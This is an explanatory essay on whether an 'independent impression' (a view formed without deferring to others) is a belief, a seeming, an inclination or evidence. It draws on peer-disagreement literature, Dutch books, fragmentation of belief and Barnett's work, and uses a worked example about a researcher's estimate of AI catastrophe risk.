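# The Epistemic Status of an Independent Impression: Belief, Seeming or Evidence

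## What an independent impression is

An independent impression is the view a person reaches on a question while setting aside what other people think about it. An all-things-considered belief takes those opinions into account, along with everything else the person has to go on. A doctor might look at a scan and suspect a fracture, then doubt it after hearing that two radiologists saw none. She can still say how the scan looked to her. Forecasters and people concerned with how groups reason find it useful to keep the impression and the belief separate. The distinction also interests epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, because it is not obvious what kind of mental state the doctor is reporting once she has changed her mind.

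The usual reference for the term is Michael Aird's *Independent impressions* (2021), a short post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Aird defines your independent impression of something as roughly what you would believe about it if you didn't adjust for peer disagreement, that is, if you ignored what others believe and how much their judgement on the topic deserves trust.

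An independent impression may draw on other people's reasons, so far as one knows them, but not on the bare fact that they hold their opinions. If a friend expects a new café to fail and points out that three earlier ones failed on the same corner, you may use the three failures, but not the fact that your friend, who has a good eye for these things, expects it to fail. An independent impression therefore need not be original. Someone who took every argument from a book can still have one, provided that the arguments persuaded them, rather than the author's reputation.

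An independent impression also differs from what forecasters call an inside view, which is a judgement based on the details of a case rather than the record of similar cases. The three failed cafés are a record of similar cases, but they belong in the independent impression. Aird made this point when a commenter proposed the names "inside beliefs" and "outside beliefs".

Aird advises keeping track of one's independent impression and all-things-considered belief separately, feeling free to report impressions that experts do not share, and making clear which of the two one is reporting. This is meant to guard against information cascades, in which each person adopts the view that earlier speakers seemed to hold and the group grows confident on very little independent thought. Aird tries to base decisions, however, on the all-things-considered belief. For example, Aird's impression is that an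 unrecoverable dystopia may well be more likely than human extinction and deserves more attention than it gets. Few people who have thought hard about such risks seem to agree, so Aird's all-things-considered belief moves some way towards their view. Aird bases research and career decisions on this adjusted belief.

### Where the term came from

Aird does not claim that any of this is original. The EA Forum's reference entry on the concept, *Independent impression*, traces it to a comment that Rolf Nelson left in April 2008 on Overcoming Bias, then a group blog about errors in human judgement. Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for what each person thought before allowing for what everybody else thought. Hal Finney took up the complaint the same day in *Naming Beliefs* (2008) and asked readers for a name. Finney used the example of guessing how many beans are in a jar. The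 guesses are more accurate on average when people write them down first than when they call them out in turn, because earlier guesses influence later ones, perhaps without the speaker noticing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, proposed "independent impression", and Anna Salamon and others seconded it. He also suggested "initial thought" and "uncorrected impression", while the economist Robin Hanson suggested "independent belief" and "first impression". According to the EA Forum, no clear consensus emerged. The other names are worth examining because a belief, a thought and an impression are not obviously the same kind of thing.

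In *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice* (2009), Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk credited Nelson with the idea of separating "individual impressions" from "beliefs", and based the former only on evidence that one has verified oneself. This is stricter than Aird's version, since it excludes a statistic that one has read but never checked. They wanted to prevent circular evidence, where an opinion passes from person to person and comes back looking like confirmation. But they opposed asking people to share only the few things they can check for themselves, because they thought far too much would be lost. In the comments, Hanson wondered whether a fact from an encyclopedia would belong with impressions or beliefs.

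The distinction was then little used until Katja Grace (2017), in *Impression track records*, suggested scoring people's impressions separately from their beliefs. Grace argued that forming good impressions and combining everybody's impressions into a good overall judgement may be different skills, and that separate scores would show who has which. People also tend to hide an impression that differs from their belief, because they suspect it is wrong and will make them look bad. Finally, a track record is meant to show how much weight a source deserves, which is easier to tell from the source's own judgements than from a blend of many people's.

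One reader of that post naturally took the word "impression" to suggest a quick first reaction, but correctly guessed that Grace meant a person's considered view before taking other people's opinions into account. In reply to another comment, Grace defined an impression as your own sense of what seems true before you consider other people's views, and a belief as what you would actually bet on. Suppose a friend describes a new project and it strikes you as stupid. Several other friends who work on similar projects are excited about it, so you decide that it will probably succeed. Your impression is still that the project is unpromising, but you believe it is promising.

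In the same year, Gregory Lewis independently drew an equivalent distinction in a defence of epistemic modesty (the policy of giving one's own opinion little special weight). He called the two kinds of credence "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". Claire Zabel pointed out that the two distinctions match.

These formulations do not all describe the same state. Nelson describes an opinion one held before hearing from anybody else. Finney and Aird describe a belief one would have had, which is normally a belief one does not have. Salamon and Rayhawk identify the impression by the evidence behind it, and Grace identifies it by how things seem. The difference often doesn't matter, but it does when someone knew what the experts thought before starting to think about the question. Such a person never held the prior opinion Nelson describes, but can still try to work out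 the hypothetical one Aird describes.

### Terms from the study of disagreement

Philosophers began to work collectively on disagreement only in this century, largely without the forum vocabulary. A few of their terms are necessary here.

A *credence* is a degree of belief, which philosophers write as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is likely but not certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) counts any difference in credence as a disagreement, though it notes that this stretches the word a little. Two people who both think an event is unlikely can disagree in this sense if one thinks it much less likely than the other does.

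An *epistemic peer* is someone about as well informed and as reliable on the question as you are. The encyclopedia's example is a sister who remembers a different name for the town where your family once went on holiday, and whose memory for such things has long proved about as good as yours. Peers can have different advantages, such as having thought about the question for longer or being less biased, as long as these cancel out.

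*First-order evidence* bears directly on the question, as a fingerprint on a safe bears on who opened it. *Higher-order evidence* bears on how reliably someone has judged the first-order evidence. In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen (2026) uses a standard example that he credits to Adam Elga. A man in a sealed chamber does a calculation and feels sure of the result, then learns that the chamber has so little oxygen that people in it make mistakes while feeling clear-headed. He should become much less confident, even though he has learned nothing about the numbers. News that a peer disagrees can have the same effect. *More hope for conciliationism* describes the resulting puzzle. The first-order evidence may still strongly support the original answer, so a person seems to ignore part of what they know whether they give way or stand firm.

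The *equal weight view* responds to that puzzle by giving a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own. Thomas Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), which is critical of the view, uses the example of a horse race. One spectator sees Horse A win and another, equally well placed, sees Horse B win. Both should suspend judgement until they learn more. People usually take the view to recommend the midpoint between two credences, so peers at 0.9 and 0.5 would both move to 0.7.

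### Nadia's three numbers

Nadia has spent a year studying whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Going by the arguments alone, she arrives at a probability of 0.40. The researchers she respects cluster near 0.10. They know the same arguments, and she cannot point to anything they have missed. All things considered, she puts it at 0.15.

Nadia could have reached 0.15 by simple averaging. If there are five researchers, each at exactly 0.10, and she counts all six people as equals, the average is (0.40 + 5 × 0.10) / 6 = 0.15. She may have used another method, and philosophers dispute whether averaging is the right one. Either way, she has moved most of the way towards the others and can still say where she started.

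Christensen describes a student, Modini, in nearly the same position. Modini is thinking about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about whether to take one box or two. On the arguments alone, she is 0.95 confident that taking two is correct. Then she learns from a survey of philosophers that a little over 70% of decision theorists agree with her and more than 20% favour taking one, and her confidence drops to 0.75. Christensen describes the 0.95 as a confidence that Modini had and gave up. Nadia, though, still reports her 0.40 in the present tense after settling on 0.15, which raises the question of what the 0.40 now is.

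Nadia's independent impression might be a belief that she holds alongside her other one. She would then have two credences in the same claim, while the usual view allows only one. It might instead be a judgement about what part of her evidence supports, which the philosopher Zach Barnett calls an inclination. A juror can think the prosecution's case was strong taken by itself and still vote to acquit after hearing the defence, without being inconsistent. Or it might be what philosophers call a seeming. A catastrophe would keep looking that likely to Nadia whatever she believes, much as a straight stick keeps looking bent in water. Finally, it might be a piece of evidence, like one instrument's reading to be considered alongside others. Finney's beans and Grace's track records both suggest treating it this way. Some of these options are compatible, since a seeming might also serve as evidence.

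The label matters because Nadia's conduct depends on it in several ways, including what she can sincerely say. If the 0.40 is a belief, she can sincerely tell an interviewer "I think there is a 40% chance." If it is a judgement on part of her evidence, that sentence misdescribes her view, and she ought to say that the arguments taken by themselves point to 40%. An audience could easily miss the difference. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has publicly given both kinds of number.

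Suppose a ticket is certain to pay Nadia $100 if the catastrophe happens. It is worth $40 to her at 0.40 and $15 at 0.15, so at a price of $25 she should buy it if she goes by her independent impression, but not if she goes by her all-things-considered belief. Aird and Grace would both have her go by the 0.15. A commenter on Aird's post argued that people should follow their independent impressions when choosing research and careers. If everyone does, the community's work will be spread out roughly as its pooled opinion would spread it, whereas people who all act on much the same all-things-considered belief may crowd into the likeliest scenario. The commenter added that people understand their own view in more detail and may find it more motivating to work from. Aird accepted these last two points but resisted the one about pooling, partly because people differ in what they are good at,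 so someone whose impression favours one problem may do more good on another. Even if the commenter is right about how a group should divide its work, that gives no reason to think that Nadia's actual confidence is 0.40, and she would still be unwise to pay $25 for the ticket.

Whether anyone may count the number again also depends on the label. Suppose Omar, who has no view of his own, asks Nadia and one of the researchers for their estimates and takes the average. If Nadia says 0.40, Omar gets 0.25. If she says 0.15, he gets 0.125, but he has counted the researchers' opinion twice, once directly and once through Nadia's answer. Under the averaging described above, her year of study gets one sixth of the weight in her 0.15 and one twelfth in Omar's 0.125. This is the circular evidence that worried Salamon and Rayhawk, and it is a good reason for Omar to want the 0.40. It is less clear whether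 Nadia may count the 0.40 again herself. She got it by weighing the arguments, so if she then treats the fact that she got it as a further argument in favour, she seems to be counting them twice.

The opening sentence of the EA Forum's entry defines an independent impression as a belief that a person forms without deferring to the beliefs of others. Aird's post refers more cautiously to what one would believe. In a reply beneath the post, Aird describes impressions as a subset of what forms the all-things-considered belief, which makes them sound more like an input to that belief than a second belief. If the entry is right, Nadia has two beliefs about the chance of the same event, 25 percentage points apart.

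## Whether an independent impression is a belief

A bookmaker could take money from anyone who held both of those beliefs. A ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens is worth $0.40 at one credence and $0.15 at the other, whether the person is buying or selling. If Nadia has both credences, the bookmaker can sell her the ticket for $0.40 and buy it back for $0.15, so she loses $0.25 whether or not the catastrophe happens.

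The loss reveals a fault only if Nadia holds both credences at the same time. If she had bought the ticket before she knew what the researchers thought and sold it after finding out, she would have lost the same amount by changing her mind on new evidence, as people often and rightly do.

A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Philosophers mostly use Dutch books to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability, an argument with some well-known weak points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that a person can refuse to bet, and that a bookmaker who took the wrong side of the bets would guarantee them a profit. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, argues that the bets only illustrate a fault that exists before anybody bets. The person puts two different values on the same thing at the same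 time and lets both guide their choices, which Armendt calls divided-mind inconsistency. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, who thought it absurd for someone's choice to depend on the form in which the options were offered. Armendt adds that a person with this fault need not be crazy or blameworthy, but that something is still wrong with their judgements.

The Dutch book by itself shows only that it would be irrational to have both credences, and people are often irrational. But Nadia doesn't seem to be irrational in this way. She would turn down the ticket at $0.40, because she thinks it is worth $0.15, and she bets, saves and plans as someone with a credence of 0.15 would. If having a credence is partly a matter of what a person is prepared to act on, which is a premise of the argument, then 0.40 is not one of her credences.

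### Two maps of one town

Perhaps Nadia does have both beliefs but uses them on different occasions. David Lewis described a similar case of his own in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but Lewis never believed their conjunction. He wrote that his beliefs were broken into overlapping fragments, each of them consistent, and that different fragments came into action in different situations.

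Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how such a person might behave. When someone on Nassau Street asks Lewis the way north, he points across the street. On the train, he points along the tracks. He behaves like someone who has two possible maps of Princeton and consults one at a time. Nobody would explain this by attributing a single impossible map to him, since it is hard to say how a person would walk around with one.

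Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, turn the idea into a general way of describing people. Their character Jack can immediately say that his neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H if you mention her name, but he struggles to answer if you ask who lives in 23-H. No single answer to whether Jack believes that Ogden lives there accounts for both reactions. Elga and Rayo therefore use a table in which each row shows the information Jack can access in one kind of situation. In the version they prefer, each row has its own full set of credences, and a rational person acts on the credences in whichever row applies.

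Nadia's table might have 0.40 in the row for debating AI and 0.15 in the row for spending money, without either row being incoherent. This might even be sensible, because Egan argues that people stuck with an unreliable way of forming beliefs can limit the damage by not letting those beliefs guide most of what they do. Egan also imagines a student who leaves a philosophy class convinced that causation doesn't exist. The student might let that belief guide what they say in the seminar but still rely on their ordinary beliefs when playing billiards.

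Some people probably are like this about AI. A researcher might argue all day as though catastrophe were quite likely, then take out a thirty-year mortgage without considering the risk. But that researcher has not noticed the conflict, whereas Nadia can give both numbers in one sentence and explain how she got from one to the other. Lewis revised his beliefs as soon as he put them together, concluding that the street and the railway both run northeast–southwest, but Nadia has put her numbers together and finds nothing to correct. Egan suggests that a good way to deal with inconsistent beliefs is to compare the evidence for each and drop the one with less support. Nadia more or less did that when she arrived at 0.15.

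Jack also fails to retrieve something he knows, whereas Nadia has the researchers' opinions clearly in mind when she says 0.40 and leaves them out on purpose. Fleisher suggests in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* that the fragmentation framework may have further uses where access to information is limited by design, which is closer to Nadia's situation. Still, adding a row to her table for when somebody asks for her independent impression, and writing 0.40 in it, would give no reason to call the number a belief. Elga and Rayo warn that if the rows become too specific, the table turns into a list of the person's dispositions and stops explaining them. The extra row would only record what we already know, that Nadia says 0.40 when asked for her impression.

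### When the impression is the belief

An impression can still be a belief. If Nadia had no idea what anyone else thought about AI, 0.40 would be her only estimate and she would be right to bet on it. She might also know what others think but rightly give it no weight. If she discovered that the five researchers had never read the arguments and had all taken their 0.10 from the same newspaper column, she would go back to 0.40, and this would again be her all-things-considered belief. So to tell whether someone's impression is a belief, one has to know both how they reached it and what they make of other people's opinions.

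Even when the two numbers match, the impression and the belief may be different states. In *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence*, Greco describes a juror in a complicated civil case who thinks the accused was at fault, then finds that other sensible jurors with the same evidence disagree. Greco contrasts this with a very simple case. If you see that the streets are wet, you immediately think it has rained, and you can see why the evidence supports this. After a long trial with conflicting evidence, you think for a while and find yourself leaning one way, but you can't see how the pieces of evidence combined to produce the leaning. Greco is tempted to say that if you go along with the leaning, you base your belief on it rather than directly on the evidence.

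On this account, the juror has both a leaning and a belief before anyone disagrees with her. When the others disagree, she gives up the belief but keeps the leaning. That would explain how Nadia can still have her 0.40 after she has stopped believing it. Greco supports the account mainly by appealing to what weighing complex evidence feels like, and admits to not knowing what to say about simple cases such as the wet streets. The question of AI catastrophe is at least complicated enough to count as a complex case.

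### Ash and Violet

In *Six Roles for Inclination*, Barnett (2024) tries to specify what remains once the belief is gone. In Barnett's example, Ash belongs to a five-player logic team. Each player works on a problem alone and votes for one of two possible answers, and the team scores a point if at least three vote correctly. Ash works through a hard problem and gets *p*. Before voting, she sneaks a look at the answer sheet of Violet, the team's star, and sees not-*p*. Ash concludes that Violet is probably right.

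Barnett argues that Ash may nevertheless do best to vote for *p*, because her vote matters only when the other four are split. Voting for *p* would not show that Ash believes it, since she has a good reason to vote for it while thinking it is probably false. Similarly, a researcher's choice of projects does not show that they believe their independent impression if they follow it because they think this helps the community to spread its efforts.

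The team wants a rule that would lead Ash to vote for *p*. "Vote for what you believe" and "vote for the answer you are most certain of" both fail, since they favour not-*p*. The players next try "vote for the answer you were most certain of at first". This works if Ash solved the problem before looking at Violet's sheet, but not if she looked first. In that case she would start out confident of not-*p*, get *p* when she worked through the problem, and still think that Violet was more likely to be right. She would never have been more confident of *p* than of not-*p*, even though her own work supports *p* just as much as it does when she solves the problem first. Nelson's description of an impression, as an opinion held before hearing from anybody else, has the same problem.

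The team finally settles on the rule that each player votes for the answer they are most certain of on their own assessment of the core evidence alone. The core evidence is the logic problem and anything else relevant except the other players' opinions, which are the testimonial evidence. Barnett calls a player's judgement on the core evidence alone an inclination. The rule gives the right result whatever order Ash does things in, but it is not yet clear what "their own assessment" means.

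### Definitions that don't work

Ash doesn't believe *p*, but her inclination might be an ordinary belief that the core evidence, meaning the problem considered without Violet, supports *p*. Barnett objects that she probably shouldn't believe this either. In a logic problem, the core evidence supports whichever answer is correct. Violet's answer is more likely to be correct, so the core evidence probably supports not-*p*. Ash can follow this reasoning and still get *p* every time she does the problem.

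Greco's juror has a similar problem, even though evidence in a trial can support a false conclusion, whereas in logic it always settles the question. On the usual description of such cases, which Greco sets out before proposing another, she should become unsure both whether the accused was at fault and whether the evidence showed that he was. The other jurors heard the same evidence, so their disagreement suggests that she may have misread it. Nadia has the same reason to doubt that the arguments about AI support 0.40. If she is modest enough to lower her probability of catastrophe to 0.15, she should probably also suspect that the arguments support something much lower than 0.40. It would therefore be slightly wrong for her to say that the arguments point to 40%, and better to say that she gets 40% when she weighs them herself.

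One possible definition of an inclination, close to Aird's, is what a person would believe if the core evidence were all they had. It gives the right answer in most cases, but Barnett has a counterexample. Barnett imagines a version of Ash who always looks at her teammates' answers unless she is alone, when she panics and can't solve anything. If the core evidence were all she had, she would be alone and have no answer, so the definition implies that she ought to leave her sheet blank, even though she has worked through the problem and got *p*.

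The same problem arises in many cases less contrived than the panic example. Suppose Nadia took up the subject only because researchers she admired were worried about it. Without their opinions, she would have spent the year on something else and would have no view about AI, yet she does have an independent impression of 0.40. Aird's wording is a little safer because it refers to what you would believe if you did not *adjust* for what others think, and Nadia could know their opinions without adjusting for them. But a nervous person might study a question properly only because they planned to adjust their answer afterwards. Without that plan, they would have reached a different answer or none. What someone would have thought in other circumstances depends on everything else that would have been different, including things unrelated to their impression. Aird did say "roughly", and the rough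 version is fine for everyday purposes.

A defender of this approach could rule out panic by asking what Ash would believe if she had only the core evidence *and* reasoned perfectly. But someone who reasons perfectly from the core evidence reaches whatever that evidence supports. Ash would then have to vote for the answer she thinks the evidence supports, and Violet is her best guide to that, so she is back to voting for not-*p*. The proposal also implies that nobody could have a mistaken impression. If a perfect reasoner would get 0.07 from the arguments about AI, then Nadia's impression would be 0.07, even though she has never considered that number. Keeping track records of people's impressions, as Grace proposed, would be pointless, since everyone with the same evidence would score the same.

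### Judging with the testimony set aside

Barnett himself thinks an inclination is a conditional judgement. Most conditional judgements add a supposition to what one knows, as when somebody says that if Harris wins Ohio she will win the presidency, but an inclination leaves out something one knows. A judge may, for example, tell a jury to disregard a video because the police obtained it without a warrant. The jurors have seen the video, but they have to reach a verdict on the rest of the evidence, and that verdict may differ from what they believe. Ash sets aside Violet's answer in much the same way.

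Barnett admits that such judgements are hard to define precisely, and offers an illustration based on the crude assumption that beliefs are just dispositions to bet. If you bet on Harris to win the presidency on condition that she wins Ohio, and she loses Ohio, neither side pays. Ash's inclination towards *p* would be a disposition to accept a bet on *p* that takes effect only if she loses the evidence of Violet's answer.

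This sounds much like asking what Ash would believe without that evidence, and Barnett says in a footnote that the difference is subtle. On the rejected analysis, we ask which bets she *would* accept if the evidence were gone, whereas on Barnett's we ask which bets she accepts *now* that take effect only if the evidence goes. If Ash panics when alone, she would accept no bets on *p* while alone. But now she is not alone and has *p* written in front of her, so she can accept a bet on it that takes effect only if she no longer has Violet's answer as evidence. Similarly, Nadia can now say what she makes of the arguments, even though she would never have read them if it weren't for the researchers.

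Whether Ash should take the bet depends on what "losing" the evidence means. If it means forgetting what Violet wrote, she should turn the bet down. She knows now that Violet got not-*p*, and forgetting this later would not make *p* any more likely. The bet makes better sense if losing the evidence means finding out that it was worthless, perhaps because Violet had guessed. Barnett uses a discovery of this kind elsewhere in the paper, and concedes that the notion of losing evidence is somewhat obscure and controversial. The illustration shows what sort of thing an inclination might be, but does not fully define it.

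Read in this way, it does remove the conflict between Nadia's numbers. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the researchers' estimates are worthless. She can have a credence of 0.40 in catastrophe on the condition that they are worthless, and about 0.1475 on the condition that they are not. Her overall credence is then

0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.1475 ≈ 0.15.

The bookmaker's trick no longer works either. He can sell Nadia a ticket for $0.40 that counts only if the estimates are worthless, and buy an ordinary ticket from her for $0.15. But if the estimates are sound, he has to refund her $0.40, and she keeps the $0.15 if there is no catastrophe. So she can hold both numbers consistently, as long as only one of them is her credence in the catastrophe itself.

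### One conditional judgement among many

This answer is a little disappointing, because a person can set aside any part of their evidence they like. Nadia could ask what she would think about AI risk without anything she had read on Wikipedia, or without anything she had learned on a Tuesday. Barnett largely accepts the objection that an inclination is just one of countless conditional judgements rather than a distinct mental state. Barnett singles inclinations out because they are useful and far more vivid than most of the others.

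Barnett imagines a student to show how vivid an independent impression can be. The student gets 3 as the answer to a maths problem, but the answer in the back of the book is 4. The student checks the work two or three times, still gets 3, and can't find a mistake. The student decides that the book is probably right, but 3 still seems correct. Nobody has this experience with the view they would hold without Tuesday's evidence, which they would have to work out.

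The vividness is hard to explain if we describe the student's state only as a judgement with the book set aside, because the Tuesday judgement has the same form. A better explanation is that the student has done the calculation and can still see each step leading to 3. Barnett seems to agree, since he goes on to call an inclination fundamentally the result of one's own reasoning. Similarly, *p* is Ash's answer because of her own work on the problem, and the conditional bet shows only when she would rely on it.

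An inclination is also like a belief in that it can be more or less rational. Barnett imagines that Ash solves a problem with Jet, who is exactly as good at logic as she is. Ash reasons flawlessly and gets *q*, while Jet makes a mistake and gets not-*q*. When they compare answers, each moves to a credence of ½, so they would now make the same bets on *q*. But if each came to think that the other had merely guessed, Jet would go back to his wrong answer and Ash to her right one. Barnett concludes that Jet's inclination is irrational in a way that Ash's is not, even though their credences are equal. This seems right, and it means that Nadia can't excuse a careless 0.40 by pointing out that she doesn't really believe it.

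### The reasoning has to be real

Logic and mathematics make trouble for anyone who wants to identify an impression with a conditional probability. The laws of probability, as philosophers often state them, give every logical truth a probability of 1. Suppose that *p* is a logical truth and that *E* is any condition with some chance of being met. Since *p* can't fail, the probability of *p* and *E* together is just the probability of *E*, so

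P(*p* given *E*) = P(*p* and *E*) / P(*E*) = P(*E*) / P(*E*) = 1.

If *p* is a logical falsehood, its probability is 0 whether *E* is that Violet guessed, that Violet is a genius or that it is raining. If Ash obeyed the laws of probability perfectly, she would have nothing to learn from Violet and could never be inclined towards a wrong answer.

The real Ash might be 0.8 confident of *p* with Violet's answer set aside and 0.3 confident with it included. If *p* is a matter of logic, both numbers violate the laws of probability, yet both may be sensible for someone who can't be sure of having reasoned correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about people who have no idea whether a claim is a logical truth. A confidence of 0.5 seems more reasonable for them than certainty, even if the claim is a logical truth and the laws therefore require certainty.

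Splitting Ash's beliefs into fragments does not solve the problem by itself. Lewis and others model a set of beliefs as a set of possible worlds. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that, on this kind of model, a necessary truth belongs to every set of beliefs, and therefore to every fragment. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, also by Elga and Rayo, develops a decision theory for people who don't know all the logical truths. It represents one mind by a family of credence functions, with successive batches of obvious logical information becoming available as the person's attention shifts. A theory like this can represent the real Ash, but only because it takes account of how far she has got with the problem.

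Another of Barnett's cases supports the same conclusion. Ash gets *p*, sees that Violet got not-*p*, and rechecks her own work. She finds a slip, redoes the problem and gets not-*p*. Barnett says that Ash's inclination has changed, because although Violet's answer prompted her to check, it plays no part in her new reasoning. The logic problem is the same and Ash is still setting Violet's answer aside, so a perfect reasoner's conditional probability would not have changed. Ash's inclination changed because she reasoned better the second time.

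A perfect reasoner might give an AI catastrophe a probability between 0 and 1, because whether one will happen is not a question of pure logic. But Nadia's impression need not match that probability. Her impression is whatever she actually gets from the arguments, including any mistakes she makes, and it will stay at 0.40 until she finds one of those mistakes.

### What other philosophers call it

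Barnett lists several other philosophers who have discussed something similar. Sliwa and Horowitz (2015) call it a "first-order attitude", Schoenfield (2015) a "judgment", and Skipper and Steglich-Petersen (2021) a "first-order judgment". Worsnip (2023) prefers "personal take", while Skipper (2023) uses a longer phrase for the verdict a person reaches without being swayed by anyone else. Barnett prefers "inclination" because it fits the experience of being drawn towards an answer and then having to decide whether to trust it. None of these philosophers uses the word "belief", though "judgment" is fairly close in meaning.

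The names suggest slightly different states. "First-order" contrasts with "higher-order", and other people's opinions are only one kind of higher-order evidence. Greco groups Sliwa and Horowitz, and Schoenfield, with philosophers who ask how people should allow for signs that they have misjudged their evidence. Those signs include being drugged or short of sleep as well as disagreement, whereas Skipper's phrase refers only to other people.

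The man who did a calculation in a chamber short of oxygen hasn't heard anyone else's answer. If he sets aside only other people's opinions of the calculation, he still has to allow for the lack of oxygen, and he should have little confidence in his result. If he also sets aside everything else that bears on his own reliability, he is left with the answer he got and felt sure of. Barnett describes an inclination both as a judgement made without the testimonial evidence and as the result of one's own reasoning, but in this case the two descriptions refer to different things.

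Something similar could easily happen to Nadia. Suppose she looks up her old forecasts and finds that the disasters she predicted happened half as often as she expected. Her record is not another person's opinion, so under Aird's definition she should take it into account and might lower her independent impression to 0.20. But when she goes through the arguments again, she still gets 0.40.

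## What has to be set aside, and whether people can do it

Nadia can't stop knowing what the researchers think while she reports her impression. If she wrote down 0.40 before asking them, she can look it up. Otherwise she has to start from what she believes now and remove their influence.

On paper this is easy. The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so Nadia's 0.40 corresponds to odds of 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.667, and her 0.15 to odds of 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 0.176. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, has a simple form for odds:

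odds with the evidence = odds without it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen, divided by its probability if it won't. Here the evidence is that the researchers' estimates cluster near 0.10. Nadia's odds of catastrophe fell from 0.667 to 0.176, so she must think this evidence is about 3.8 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. To set the researchers' opinions aside, she multiplies her current odds by that factor, which returns them to 0.667 and her probability to 0.667 / 1.667 = 0.40.

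This was bound to work, because the factor came from the two numbers. If Nadia has forgotten the 0.40, she needs another way to find the factor. If she guesses 3, she will get 0.35, and if she guesses 5, she will get 0.47.

The factor is hard to estimate. If the five researchers reached their views separately, each opinion might count about 1.3 to 1 against catastrophe, since five such factors multiply to roughly 3.8. If they talked each other into the same view, one opinion might account for nearly all of the combined factor. They have also read the same arguments as Nadia. If she were certain what those arguments support, and the researchers had nothing else to go on, she would learn nothing more from their opinions and the factor would be 1. Their opinions count against catastrophe only because she may have misjudged the arguments, so the factor depends on how much she trusts her own reasoning.

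If Nadia averages, the other five opinions don't even change her odds by a fixed factor. If she had started at 0.70 instead of 0.40, the average would be 0.20, and the same five opinions would count about 9.3 to 1 against. She can still undo the average, since 6 × 0.15 − 5 × 0.10 = 0.40, but only if she remembers that she averaged.

### Evidence one already has

Philosophers of science have a similar difficulty, which they call the problem of old evidence. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. In 1980 Clark Glymour argued that the usual Bayesian account can't allow for this. On that account, evidence *E* supports a theory *H* if *H* is more probable given *E* than it was before. But if everyone is already certain of *E*, its probability is 1, and

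P(*H* given *E*) = P(*H* and *E*) / P(*E*) = P(*H*) / 1 = P(*H*).

So *E* apparently makes no difference to *H*. Similarly, Nadia is certain what the researchers think, so her probability of catastrophe given their opinions is the 0.15 she already has.

*The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) argues that the Bayesian theory treats old evidence exactly as it should. This is partly right, because Nadia has already allowed for the researchers' opinions and would be wrong to lower her 0.15 again. But she wants to know how much those opinions have already lowered it. She can't find out by supposing that the researchers *don't* hold them, because she gives that a probability of 0 and would have to divide by it in the formula. It is also the wrong supposition, because researchers who didn't say 0.10 might say 0.50, and Nadia's independent impression is not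 what she would think if they did.

Some philosophers reply that nobody should be completely certain of anything except a logical truth, but this hardly helps. Suppose Nadia is 0.999 certain that she has the researchers' estimates right, and would go back to 0.40 if she had them wrong. Her overall credence is 0.999 × 0.15 + 0.001 × 0.40 = 0.15025. Their opinions would have lowered her credence by a fortieth of a percentage point if we measure their effect by the difference between this and 0.15.

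Colin Howson's answer was to calculate the probability relative to everything one knows *apart from* the old evidence. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) makes the related argument that there was never a real problem, because the probabilities in Bayes' rule concern how likely the evidence would be if a theory were true. We can ask how likely Mercury's drift would be if Einstein were right, even though we know it happens. Similarly, Nadia can ask how likely the researchers would be to settle near 0.10 if a catastrophe were coming, without pretending she doesn't know where they settled.

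This seems to be the right question, but knowing the answer makes it harder to judge. The same paper warns that people may fit a theory to old evidence and then overestimate how strongly the theory predicted it. Nadia might tell herself that researchers with comfortable jobs would be relaxed whatever the danger. Her factor would then be too close to 1, and she would take out too little.

### More than subtraction

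Howson's proposal requires some idea of what would remain without the old evidence. Barnett shows why removing evidence takes more than deleting an item from a list. In his example, Ash's team has to say whether *p* is a tautology. Ash draws up a truth table, which lists every combination of truth and falsehood for the parts of *p*, and finds that *p* is true on every line. She is sure of her table but less sure what "tautology" means. She remembers it as meaning a logical truth, so she concludes that the answer is yes. Then she sees that Violet has answered no, and decides that the word probably means a contradiction instead.

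If Ash set aside only Violet's answer, she would keep her new belief about the word and conclude from her own table that *p* is not a tautology. Her impression would have switched to match Violet's. Barnett thinks this is the wrong result, because Violet's answer was Ash's only reason for changing her mind about the word. When Ash sets the answer aside, she must also set aside whatever depended on it, so her inclination is still that *p* is a tautology.

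Nadia could easily get this wrong. Suppose she reached 0.40 by multiplying a 0.8 chance that companies will build AI capable of causing a catastrophe by a 0.5 chance that it would then cause one. On hearing the researchers' estimates, she decides that she was too confident about what companies will build and lowers the 0.8 to 0.3, which brings her answer down to 0.15. A month later somebody asks for her independent impression. She ignores the researchers' estimates but still multiplies 0.3 by 0.5 and reports 0.15, perhaps having forgotten where the 0.3 came from.

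By contrast, Ash's inclination did change when Violet's answer led her to recheck her work and find a slip. She could justify that new answer without mentioning Violet, whereas here she has no other reason to doubt what "tautology" means. So Barnett's criterion is what justifies a judgement, not what caused it. If the researchers' doubts send Nadia back to a paper and she finds a real gap in its argument, her lower estimate is her own.

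An impression can pass this test and still be less independent than it looks. If Ash rechecks her work only when Violet disagrees, she will catch mistakes that make their answers differ but miss the ones they share. Each correction is justified by the logic problem alone, but her answers will match Violet's more often than if she had checked everything. Anyone who counts them as separate sources should allow for this.

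### Whose opinions to leave out

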